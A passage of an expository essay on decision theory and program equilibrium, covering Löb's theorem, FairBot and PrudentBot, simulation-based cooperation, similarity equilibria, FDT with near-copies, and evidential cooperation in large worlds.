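In words, if PA proves that φ would be true if it were provable, then PA proves φ. This is surprising because "if φ is provable, then φ is true" looks like a harmless expression of trust in PA, which ought to hold for any φ at all. Yet PA can prove it only for statements that it already proves. Take φ to be "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and the theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it also proves that 0 = 1. That is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (The same restriction makes it hard for a reasoner to trust a successor that uses the same axioms.)

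The proof of Löb's theorem starts by using a standard technique for self-reference to construct a sentence ψ for which PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The rest of the proof relies on two basic facts and on PA's ability to prove both of them about itself. The first is that if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. The second is that if PA proves an implication and its "if" part, it also proves the "then" part.

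1. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because a proof of ψ converts into a proof of the equivalent sentence.
2. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by combining proofs.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because whenever ψ is provable, it is also provable that ψ is provable.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the theorem's assumption that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
5. PA ⊢ ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to ψ.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ, because PA can recognise the proof that line 5 completes.
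7. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

The self-reference in ψ replaces the endless chain of "I'll cooperate once I know that you will, once you know that I will" with a finite proof.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two programmers have written FairBot in different ways. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

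1. PA ⊢ □A → B. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 will.
2. PA ⊢ □B → A, for the same reason with the programs exchanged.
3. PA ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anyone who can prove both statements together can prove each separately.
5. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program's condition for cooperating is met, and they cooperate.

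The argument depends only on what the programs do, so one can be written in Python and the other in C++. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as these share a suitable common core. FairBot also can't be exploited if PA proves only truths, because it then never cooperates with a program that defects on it. An opponent of FairBot can therefore get 2 by provably cooperating and at most 1 by defecting, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

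The six-line argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for anybody. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program sounds nicer than FairBot, and it never exploits anyone. But replacing "cooperates" with "defects" throughout the argument shows that two of these programs defect on each other. In both cases, the programs end up taking whichever act they try to prove the other will take.

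They also describe a program that is closer to the matching argument for the twins. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy the proof is trivial, since both halves of the conditional are the same claim. But this is the "if" of ordinary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. It therefore can't answer Gibbard and Harper's question of what would happen if a player did something she isn't going to do.

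### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, though it may seem decent. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, with a risk of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With the right payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody thinks she should cooperate with the virus by infecting her friends.

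Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

FairBot passes that test. It defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the test uses PA+1, which can prove that PA is consistent. Once FairBot has passed, PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot will, which is the same rule FairBot follows. The six-line argument then applies as before, and the two cooperate. PrudentBot passes its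 own DefectBot test for the same reason, so it also cooperates with itself.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs something like a test of its opponent against a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose that a program bases its choice only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates, so the program cannot tell the two apart and must cooperate with both.

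PrudentBot's test still isn't quite right. It should check whether its own defection would lose it the opponent's cooperation, but it checks how the opponent treats a different program. When Filan raised this, Oesterheld agreed that the method was hacky, but neither could say how to define the right test in general. Oesterheld also doubted that one should always exploit CooperateBot. A clever opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that checks for cooperation with that one, and so on. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the next program in the hierarchy. On the other hand, many real opponents are just bad programs. Filan once entered a tournament for short JavaScript programs in which many entries only searched the opponent's code for a friendly-looking string.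 Oesterheld guessed that 30% of entries in such tournaments do nothing useful.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write another that singles it out for punishment. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard by which PrudentBot might be optimal and did not find one. Their "TrollBot", for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot.

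### Programs with limited time

Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program. No procedure can determine, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists, so a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch therefore defined FairBot_k, which checks every possible proof up to a length of about k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate.

If k is tiny, two copies find nothing and defect. To show that they cooperate when k is large, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □_n mean "has a proof of at most n characters". Suppose that f(k) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Then:

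If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is some number K such that PA proves that p(k) holds for all k > K.

The exact growth condition depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to describe and check it. Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let f(k) = k. The premise holds because FairBot_k is defined to cooperate when there is a short enough proof of cooperation. So two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold.

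This works because one general proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few lines, plus the roughly log k characters needed to write k down. The search limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof the programs have to find.

Critch shows that two programs are guaranteed to cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Both must search far enough and allow extra proof length for opponents with long code, but they don't need to be copies or have the same limit on proof length.

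Searching far enough could still take an absurdly long time, because the time needed to check strings in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and that programs which tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But the programmers would have to agree on a good deal in advance, which brings back some of CliqueBot's fragility. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that a pair of programs using more flexible search methods could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they left building such a pair as an open problem.

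### Simulation with a way out

Proofs are also of little use if the opponent is a large neural network, since it may be impossible to prove anything interesting about what it will do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to running the opponent and finds a simple way to stop the regress. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how the opponent would play against it, and makes the same move.

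When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level the chain has a probability ε of stopping, so it stops eventually, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99 for ε = 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so they all cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

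Unlike FairBot, this program cooperates with a defector with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, a player who submits DefectBot against it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. A program that defects with probability q averages 2 − (1 − 2ε)q, so defecting lowers the player's average as long as ε is less than one half.

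*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate despite their different approaches, whereas rival CliqueBots defect on one another. FairBot can prove that the simulator will cooperate if FairBot does. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that the simulator will cooperate, so both do. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and the simulator occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. The adjusted PrudentBot accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with high probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

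### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

Mutual cooperation is one of many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, provided that each gets at least her minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the most she can secure when everyone else is trying to keep her payoff low, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is 1.

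Oesterheld described to Filan an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the second averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The programs enforce this arrangement just as CliqueBot enforces the equal one, by defecting if the opponent's code differs from the required code. The exploited player can't do better by switching programs, because any other program would get her at most 1. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. So the theorems show that fair cooperation can be stable, but they give no reason to expect it over the alternatives, and players who disagree about which outcome to accept still have a bargaining problem.

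Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing program texts, which is fragile. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how many of the same outcomes programs can reach if they only simulate each other.

With three players, Oesterheld's original program may never stop. If each program usually simulates both of the others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. For ε = 0.01, the chance that the process ever stops is about 1%. The solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program acts without simulating anything. Otherwise it crosses that number off and runs all the programs on the rest of the list, so every branch stops at the same point in the list. A program can also cross off more numbers to check earlier simulated rounds, and it can punish an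 opponent for what happened in any of them. With this shared list, the programs can sustain any outcome in which every player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff. They can also use the list to coordinate their actions, which Tennenholtz's programs cannot do.

This approach requires more coordination beforehand. Everyone has to use the same source of random numbers in the same way, and the neat correspondence with a repeated game holds only if they also use the same ε.

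Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation alone cannot achieve some cooperative outcomes without shared randomness. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all three cooperate. If the first pirate steals the gold while the others cooperate, she gets 14 and they get nothing. One lawyer cannot stop her, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. The threat of two lawyers would deter theft if the other pirates could be sure of acting together, but each of their programs runs its own simulations with its own random numbers. The first pirate can submit a program that steals with probability 3/4 and ensures that each of the others detects theft at most 3/4 of the time, independently of one another and of whether she really steals. Both then hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and she averages at least 10.75.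 Punishing her by stealing as well doesn't deter her either, since she still averages about 10.66.

A more careful simulator can sometimes help. Suppose Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. Bob receives double, and can keep all $6 or return $4 and keep $2. Bob's program is greedy (keeps everything) with probability q and is otherwise fair (returns $4). If Ann's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, Bob averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q). For q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 he would get by always being fair. If Ann's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, he averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is about $1.69 for q = 1/4 and never more than $2. Bob then does best to submit a program that is always fair. His program needn't simulate Ann's, so hers can run his twice without starting a regress.

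The prisoner's dilemma is easier because, with the payoffs used here, each player's choice contributes separately to the total. A player gets 2 if her opponent cooperates, plus 1 if she herself defects. Cooper and colleagues show that in such games, simulation without shared randomness sustains every outcome that players can reach independently and that gives each player more than her minimax payoff. Oesterheld told Filan in February 2026 that nobody yet had a full account of what simulation can achieve for games in general.

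### Can a causal theorist submit FairBot?

These proofs refute the claim that cooperation in a single play, without enforcement, is incoherent. A pair of CooperateBots would refute it too, but the FairBot result shows more, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Two such programs do not have to wait for each other forever, though it was reasonable to worry that they would. Barasz and colleagues note that the set-up assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and they say their theorems show that a better approach to decisions is possible, not that it is practical.

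Critch goes further and concludes that the result challenges CDT. He imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer can affect the other. In purely causal terms, one of them would seem to do better by printing D and getting 3. Critch answers that this outcome is logically impossible, since no program can defect on FairBot and have FairBot cooperate with it.

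He is right about FairBot, but a causal theorist can agree and submit FairBot herself. She chooses which program to send, and the other program will read it, so her choice causally affects her opponent's act. If the other player has submitted FairBot, then sending FairBot causes her to get 2 and sending DefectBot causes her to get 1. The definition of a program equilibrium already applies her test, because it holds the other player's program fixed and compares what different submissions would cause. The FairBots in their separate rooms each follow a rule that their author chose earlier, for good causal reasons, rather than weighing up what to print. In the same way, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box before Newcomb's predictor had made its forecast. The players influence each other through their code, so their cooperation isn't acausal in the strict sense.

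CDT does worse if the program has to make the decision itself. Suppose the player submits a program that reads its opponent's code and then chooses by CDT. It defects against FairBot because its output comes too late to change FairBot's. FairBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects too, and each player gets 1. An evidential theorist will say that the program chose badly, while a causal theorist will say that its author chose badly by submitting it, and that the program was right to take 1 when the only alternative left was 0. Barasz and colleagues compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem. Lewis would have recognised this standoff between the two theories, which theorems about FairBot do not resolve.

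## How alike must two agents be?

A causal theorist defects against anyone whose act she cannot affect, however alike they are. An evidential reasoner cooperates with an exact copy, but she is unlikely to meet one, so she needs to know how much resemblance is enough, which she can work out from the payoffs.

### The threshold

With the payoffs used so far, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and let q be the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2p to her on average, and defecting is worth 2q + 1. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates when

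p − q > 1/2

The gap between p and q is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a player whose choice is independent of hers. If the other player matches her with the same probability m whichever act she chooses, then p = m and q = 1 − m, so the gap is 2m − 1. This exceeds 1/2 when m is above 75%. At exactly 75%, both acts have an expected payoff of 1.5.

More generally, she cooperates if the gap is larger than what she gives up by cooperating divided by what she gains when the other player cooperates. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, she gives up $1,000 and gains $1,000,000, so a gap over 0.001 is enough, which is where his figure of 50.05% comes from.

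The rule assumes that cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. In Hofstadter's game, defecting gains a player $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so she has to compare the two expected payoffs. Against one opponent who matches her choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

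A high rate of matching choices does not by itself justify cooperation. Suppose two people each cooperate 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons. They will make the same choice 90.5% of the time, but the gap is zero, because each is just as likely to cooperate when the other defects as when the other cooperates. An evidential reasoner should defect against such a person. To estimate the gap, she has to know what the other player does on the rare occasions when she defects, and with a very distant partner she has no record of those choices.

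### Similarity equilibria

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of reasoning into a definition of equilibrium and uses it to model how language models respond to being told how similar they are to an opponent. Each player has a similarity value s, which is the probability she assigns to another player switching strategies in the same way if she does. A strategy that everyone is using is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching to another one, given that each of the others switches with her with probability s and otherwise keeps the original strategy.

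In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get 1 each. A defector who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other follows, which happens with probability s, and 0 otherwise. Her average is 2s, so she gains by switching if s is above 1/2. Two cooperators get 2 each. A cooperator who switches to defecting gets 1 if the other follows and 3 otherwise. Her average is 3 − 2s, so she gains by switching if s is below 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when s is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when s is below 1/2.

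This threshold is the same as before because s is the difference between p and q. If the other player follows her with probability s and otherwise does what it would have done anyway, her switch to cooperating makes its cooperation more likely by s. The threshold falls to 1/5 if cooperation gives the other player 5 instead of 2, and to 1/10 if it gives 10. Multiplying every payoff by 10 does not change the threshold.

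If s is 0, nobody follows a player who switches strategies, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. If s is 1, everybody follows her, so she effectively chooses for the whole group, and the only equilibria are the strategies that give the highest payoff when everyone uses them.

Intermediate values of s can also determine which of several Nash equilibria the players reach. Suppose two hunters each choose between hare and stag. A hare is worth 3 and can be caught alone, while hunting stag is worth 5 to each hunter if both do it and nothing to a hunter who does it alone. Both hunting hare and both hunting stag are Nash equilibria. A hare hunter who switches to stag expects 5s, so when s is above 3/5, both hunting hare is no longer a similarity equilibrium, and only the better outcome, both hunting stag, remains one.

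Some games have no similarity equilibrium at all for certain values of s. For example, suppose two sellers each set a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns her own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Suppose s is 0.45. If both charge 5, a seller who cuts her price to 4 expects 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1, so she cuts it. The same reasoning takes them from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. But if both charge 2, a seller who raises her price to 5 expects 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, so they go back up to 5. Kundu and colleagues prove that choosing prices at random doesn't produce an equilibrium either, and that this game has none for s between 2/5 and 1/2.

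A statement like "you are 60% similar" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the other player does the same as her 60% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. Or it might mean that the other player follows her reasoning 60% of the time and otherwise defects, as standard game theory recommends. Cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is worth 1. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the reasoning of the models they tested.

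They don't expect to settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason in this way, since a causal theorist would not.

### Designing policies that respond to similarity

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, had earlier studied a version that a causal theorist can accept. Two designers each submit a policy to play the game for them. Each policy receives only a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, whereas FairBot can read its opponent's code.

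In the simplest case, each designer picks a cut-off, and her policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than the cut-off. This number is the distance between the two cut-offs plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both designers choose a cut-off of 1, the distance is zero, so both policies always cooperate and each designer gets 2.

Suppose one designer lowers her cut-off to 0.9. The distance is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, or 80% of the time. The other policy cooperates 90% of the time. She gains 0.2 by defecting more often and loses 0.2 because the other policy cooperates less often, so she breaks even. The other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as her own, which again matches the threshold of 1/2. If cooperation were worth any more to the other side, she would lose by lowering her cut-off.

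How much cooperation the designers can sustain depends on the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the payoffs are the usual ones, the shared cut-off in equilibrium can't be higher than the peak of the curve. The policies therefore cooperate at most half the time, and each designer's average payoff is at most 1.5. In the first case too, it is an equilibrium for both designers to choose policies that always defect, so they may not use a measure of similarity even when a usable one is available.

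Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how different the players are is enough to sustain any outcome that gives every player more than her minimax payoff, if the measure is suitably chosen. This includes unfair outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. But the measures that sustain unfair outcomes are peculiar. They may count two different policies as identical while counting one of them as different from its own copy.

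More natural measures rule this out. Suppose that the measure treats both players alike, that no policy scores as more similar to a given policy than its own copy does, and that a high score gives little information about the other policy. Suppose also that the game is symmetric and each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Then both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. This is mainly because a designer who was getting less could do better by copying the other designer's policy. The bargaining problem that arises for programs is therefore largely absent for policies whose only input is a natural measure of similarity.

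Finding these policies is harder than proving that they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. When the networks took turns adapting to each other, they generally learned to defect. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these runs, 26 converged on partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77.

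A designer can pick a cooperative policy for purely causal reasons, as with FairBot, but this doesn't settle what an agent should do if it has to make the choice itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

These models take the degree of similarity as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that estimate it from experience. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its surroundings and revises their probabilities as it observes more. The paper's embedded agent instead has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. It predicts its own acts, treats each one as evidence about which universe it is in, and chooses as EDT recommends.

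Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma that two such agents play repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates in order to be treated well later. The agents are identical but don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the other is its copy, and assumes that if it isn't, the other's policy was drawn independently from the same range of possibilities as its own. The gap p − q is then the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and the agent cooperates once this exceeds 1/2.

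Suppose α is 0.25, so both agents start by defecting. A copy is certain to match, whereas an unrelated agent might have cooperated by now, so every round of mutual defection is evidence that the other is a copy. Let m(k) be the initial probability that a policy drawn at random would defect for k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

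α / (α + (1 − α) · m(k))

With α = 0.25, this rises above 1/2 once m(k) falls below 1/3. From then on, both agents cooperate in every round. If policies that always defect account for at least a third of the initial probability, m(k) never falls below 1/3 and the agents defect forever. An agent that mistakes a permanent defector for its copy will cooperate once, get 0 and see that it was wrong.

The result therefore depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses should make α large. They use a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. The program for a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as the program for one with two different agents of similar complexity, since the second agent repeats the first. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some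 information about the rest of its universe.

But "some information" may be too little for cooperation, which needs a gap of more than 1/2. The length comparison also considers only a copy and one particular alternative. There are a great many alternatives, and together they may be more probable than a copy even if each is far less probable. Their total probability depends partly on the programming language used to measure length.

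Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, in repeated games where such agents see each other's acts and know their own payoffs, the agents will with high probability eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including those about how its own acts relate to other agents' acts, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. If the agents all start with the same beliefs, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which they share a single account of how their acts depend on each other. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of either kind, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

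Both proofs assume that each agent's prior gives nonzero probability to the true universe, including the agents themselves. This is demanding because the agents' behaviour depends on their priors. Adding the true universe to one agent's list of hypotheses can change how that agent behaves, which changes the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that avoids this circularity, but only for idealised agents. These agents rely on a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Each agent must also give nonzero probability to every act available to it, because it can't work out what it would learn from an act it is certain not to perform.

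The agents can't learn from experience that their reasoning about the alternatives is right. Twins who always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one of them had defected. Meulemans and colleagues describe a different agent that thinks causally but suspects that its surroundings copy whatever it does. It comes to cooperate under the same condition on α, and it never sees evidence that it is wrong about the causes. The problem gets much worse if agents are also unsure about their payoffs. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never test the belief. Every combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so we learn almost nothing about an outcome from knowing that it is one.

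### Does FDT cooperate with a near-copy?

An evidential reasoner can treat similarity as a matter of degree because probabilities come in degrees. FDT's case for cooperating seems all or nothing, because it relies on the twins computing the same function. It is not obvious whether that case still holds if the functions are only nearly the same.

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Kollin argues that an FDT agent would then defect. No real agent can carry out all the calculations an ideal theory requires. Each has to take shortcuts, and two agents will almost certainly take different ones, so they compute different functions. When one agent supposes that her function has a different output, the other agent's function stays the same. Defecting is then better by 1 whatever the other agent does, so both defect. Kollin complains that *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence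 of FDT, allows the twin to run "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm without explaining why that would be enough.

Kollin prefers an evidential form of the theory. If both agents are trying to do what the same ideal theory recommends, each agent's choice is evidence about what that ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other will choose. Similar agents can cooperate on this basis without being identical.

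This works only if the agents are uncertain about the ideal recommendation. Suppose each agent follows it 95% of the time and their errors are independent. The gap then depends on how confident an agent is, before she chooses, that the recommendation is to cooperate:

| Confidence that the ideal recommendation is to cooperate | Gap (p − q) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.14 |

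An agent who is 99% confident that the ideal theory recommends cooperating would attribute her own defection to a mistake, which would tell her little about the other agent. The gap is then below 1/2, so she defects despite her confidence. Kollin says that the correlation matters only if nothing the agent already knows screens it off. But an agent who understands her own theory well is likely to know something that does. Exact copies don't have this problem, because they make the same mistakes.

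An FDT agent might reply that the other agent could be using the same shortcuts. By the usual calculation, she should cooperate if she thinks this is more than 50% likely. Kollin answers that there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the probability will be far too low. Agents might settle on a standard method, but an agent with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to use the same method as a weaker one. If agents did become more alike, the evidential case for cooperating would also be stronger.

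A better reply is that the prisoner's dilemma is easy enough that two agents who take different shortcuts on hard problems might both apply the ideal theory to it exactly, just as two calculators that round differently still agree about 2 + 2. Kollin objects that the agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place. This follows if an agent's whole table of situations and acts counts as a single function, because one different entry then makes it a different function. That standard seems too strict, since a disagreement about some unrelated problem needn't affect what either agent does here. Kollin's other objection is harder to answer. Real situations are rarely as simple as the textbook dilemma, so agents will seldom be able to apply the ideal theory to them exactly.

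Kollin also considers agents who deliberately reason as if they were following the ideal theory perfectly. Each imagines an ideal agent playing against someone who is only pretending to be ideal. The pretender will cooperate because she expects to face an ideal agent like herself, so the ideal agent can safely defect. Both players reason this way, so both defect.

One reader replied to Kollin that this takes the rules about functions too seriously. The reader argued that saying two agents compute the same function is just a practical way to model what happens when one of them decides, and that different agents may reasonably model it differently. An FDT agent could then treat a near-copy as a copy, but she would need to know which differences are small enough to ignore. Describing her function as "do whatever is rational" links her to every rational agent, including many who will defect,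 while describing it down to the last line of code links her to almost nobody. FDT has no agreed rule for choosing between these descriptions.

So FDT can handle uncertainty about whether two agents compute the same function, but it has no established account of agents who are known to compute slightly different ones. Its defenders could specify how probable another function's outputs become on the supposition that the agent's own function had a different output, but this would require the general theory of impossible suppositions that Yudkowsky and Soares lacked. Defenders could instead use ordinary conditional probabilities, as Kollin suggests, but then they would need another way to distinguish the twin's choice from the smoking lesion. Kollin acknowledges that Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion, is usually thought to count against the evidential form. Meulemans and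 colleagues left FDT out of their framework, partly because they found it hard to formalise for agents who make a series of decisions.

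## Can strangers who will never meet make a deal?

In most of the games so far, each player has known that the other exists and what the other wants. Strangers who will never meet lack that knowledge. Suppose a forester wants there to be as many forests as possible, wherever they are, and a musician wants the same for concerts. They live too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. Each has 10 units of labour. In the forester's world, where the soil is poor but good performers are common, one unit produces either one forest or three concerts. In the musician's world, it produces either one concert or three forests.

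If each works for their own aim, there will be 10 forests and 10 concerts, but if each works for the other's aim, there will be 30 of each. The forester will never see the musician's forests, but she still wants them to exist. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that an agent who cares only about its own experiences, its own conduct or its own neighbourhood has nothing to gain from such a trade.

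The forester cannot ask the musician anything, so she has to estimate three quantities. One is the probability e that someone like him exists. Another is the probability r that he would correctly work out that she wants forests. The third is the gap p − q from the discussion of similarity, which is how much more likely he is to work for her aim if she works for his. If she switches to concerts, she gives up 10 forests and gains 30 × e × r × (p − q) on average, so she should switch if

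e × r × (p − q) > 1/3

If all three are 0.7, their product is 0.343, which is just enough, but at 0.69 each it falls to 0.329, which is too little.

They also have to settle on the same deal. The forester might think of a deal where she spends half her labour on concerts and he spends all of his on forests. She would get 35 forests and he would get 15 concerts, which is still better for both than no trade. He might just as reasonably think of the opposite deal. If each acts on the deal that favours them, there will be 20 forests and 20 concerts instead of 30 of each.

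Finally, neither can check whether the other has delivered. Each has a reason to give only if their own choice bears on the other's. This dependence could come from prediction or from similar reasoning. With prediction, each would work out in detail how the other would decide, perhaps by simulation, and give only if the other would. FairBots do something similar by reading each other's code, but the forester has no code to read. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks that probably only superhuman AI systems could trade by simulating each other, but that humans might be able to rely on similar reasoning.

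For agents who are not identical, whether their decisions are linked may depend on what they believe. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that are true if the agents hold them. If the forester and the musician both believe that their choices are linked, and act on it, they are right. They are also right if both believe that their choices are unrelated, but then they don't trade.

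### Weak links to a great many agents

Oesterheld's proposal, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), uses similar reasoning. Modern physics suggests that the universe is vast, or one of many, so there are probably many other agents, some of whom think about these problems much as we do. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own standard, or 100 units by other agents' standards, for example by creating a happy society that makes art. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about interesting art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to help is evidence that the other will help too.

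Oesterheld does not assume the correlation is strong. Suppose 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us at all, and each of the remaining 0.01% is only 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. If that 0.01% amounts to a billion agents, we should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if we cooperate than if we don't.

Larger numbers favor cooperation, even though a larger universe also has more agents who need help, as the forester's case shows. With one musician and a gap of 1%, she would give up 10 forests for an expected 0.3. Now suppose there are a million foresters like her and a million musicians, each 1% more likely to switch if she does. If she switches, she should expect about 10,000 more foresters to switch, which loses 100,000 forests, and about 10,000 more musicians to switch, which produces 300,000. Her own 10 forests hardly matter next to these totals, and neither does the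 strength of the correlation, because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Treutlein's model makes this general. Each of n players has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. If players of type s follow plan α(s), the expected utility of a player of type t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(s | t) · u(s, t)

where u(s, t) is what one player of type s produces for type t by following α(s), and P(s | t) is the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player being of type s. When n is large, the first term, which is what she produces for herself, is negligible. A deal then benefits her if what the other types would give her type outweighs what players of her own type would give up, with each type weighted by how common she thinks it is. If she is certain that everyone shares her type, there is nobody to trade with.

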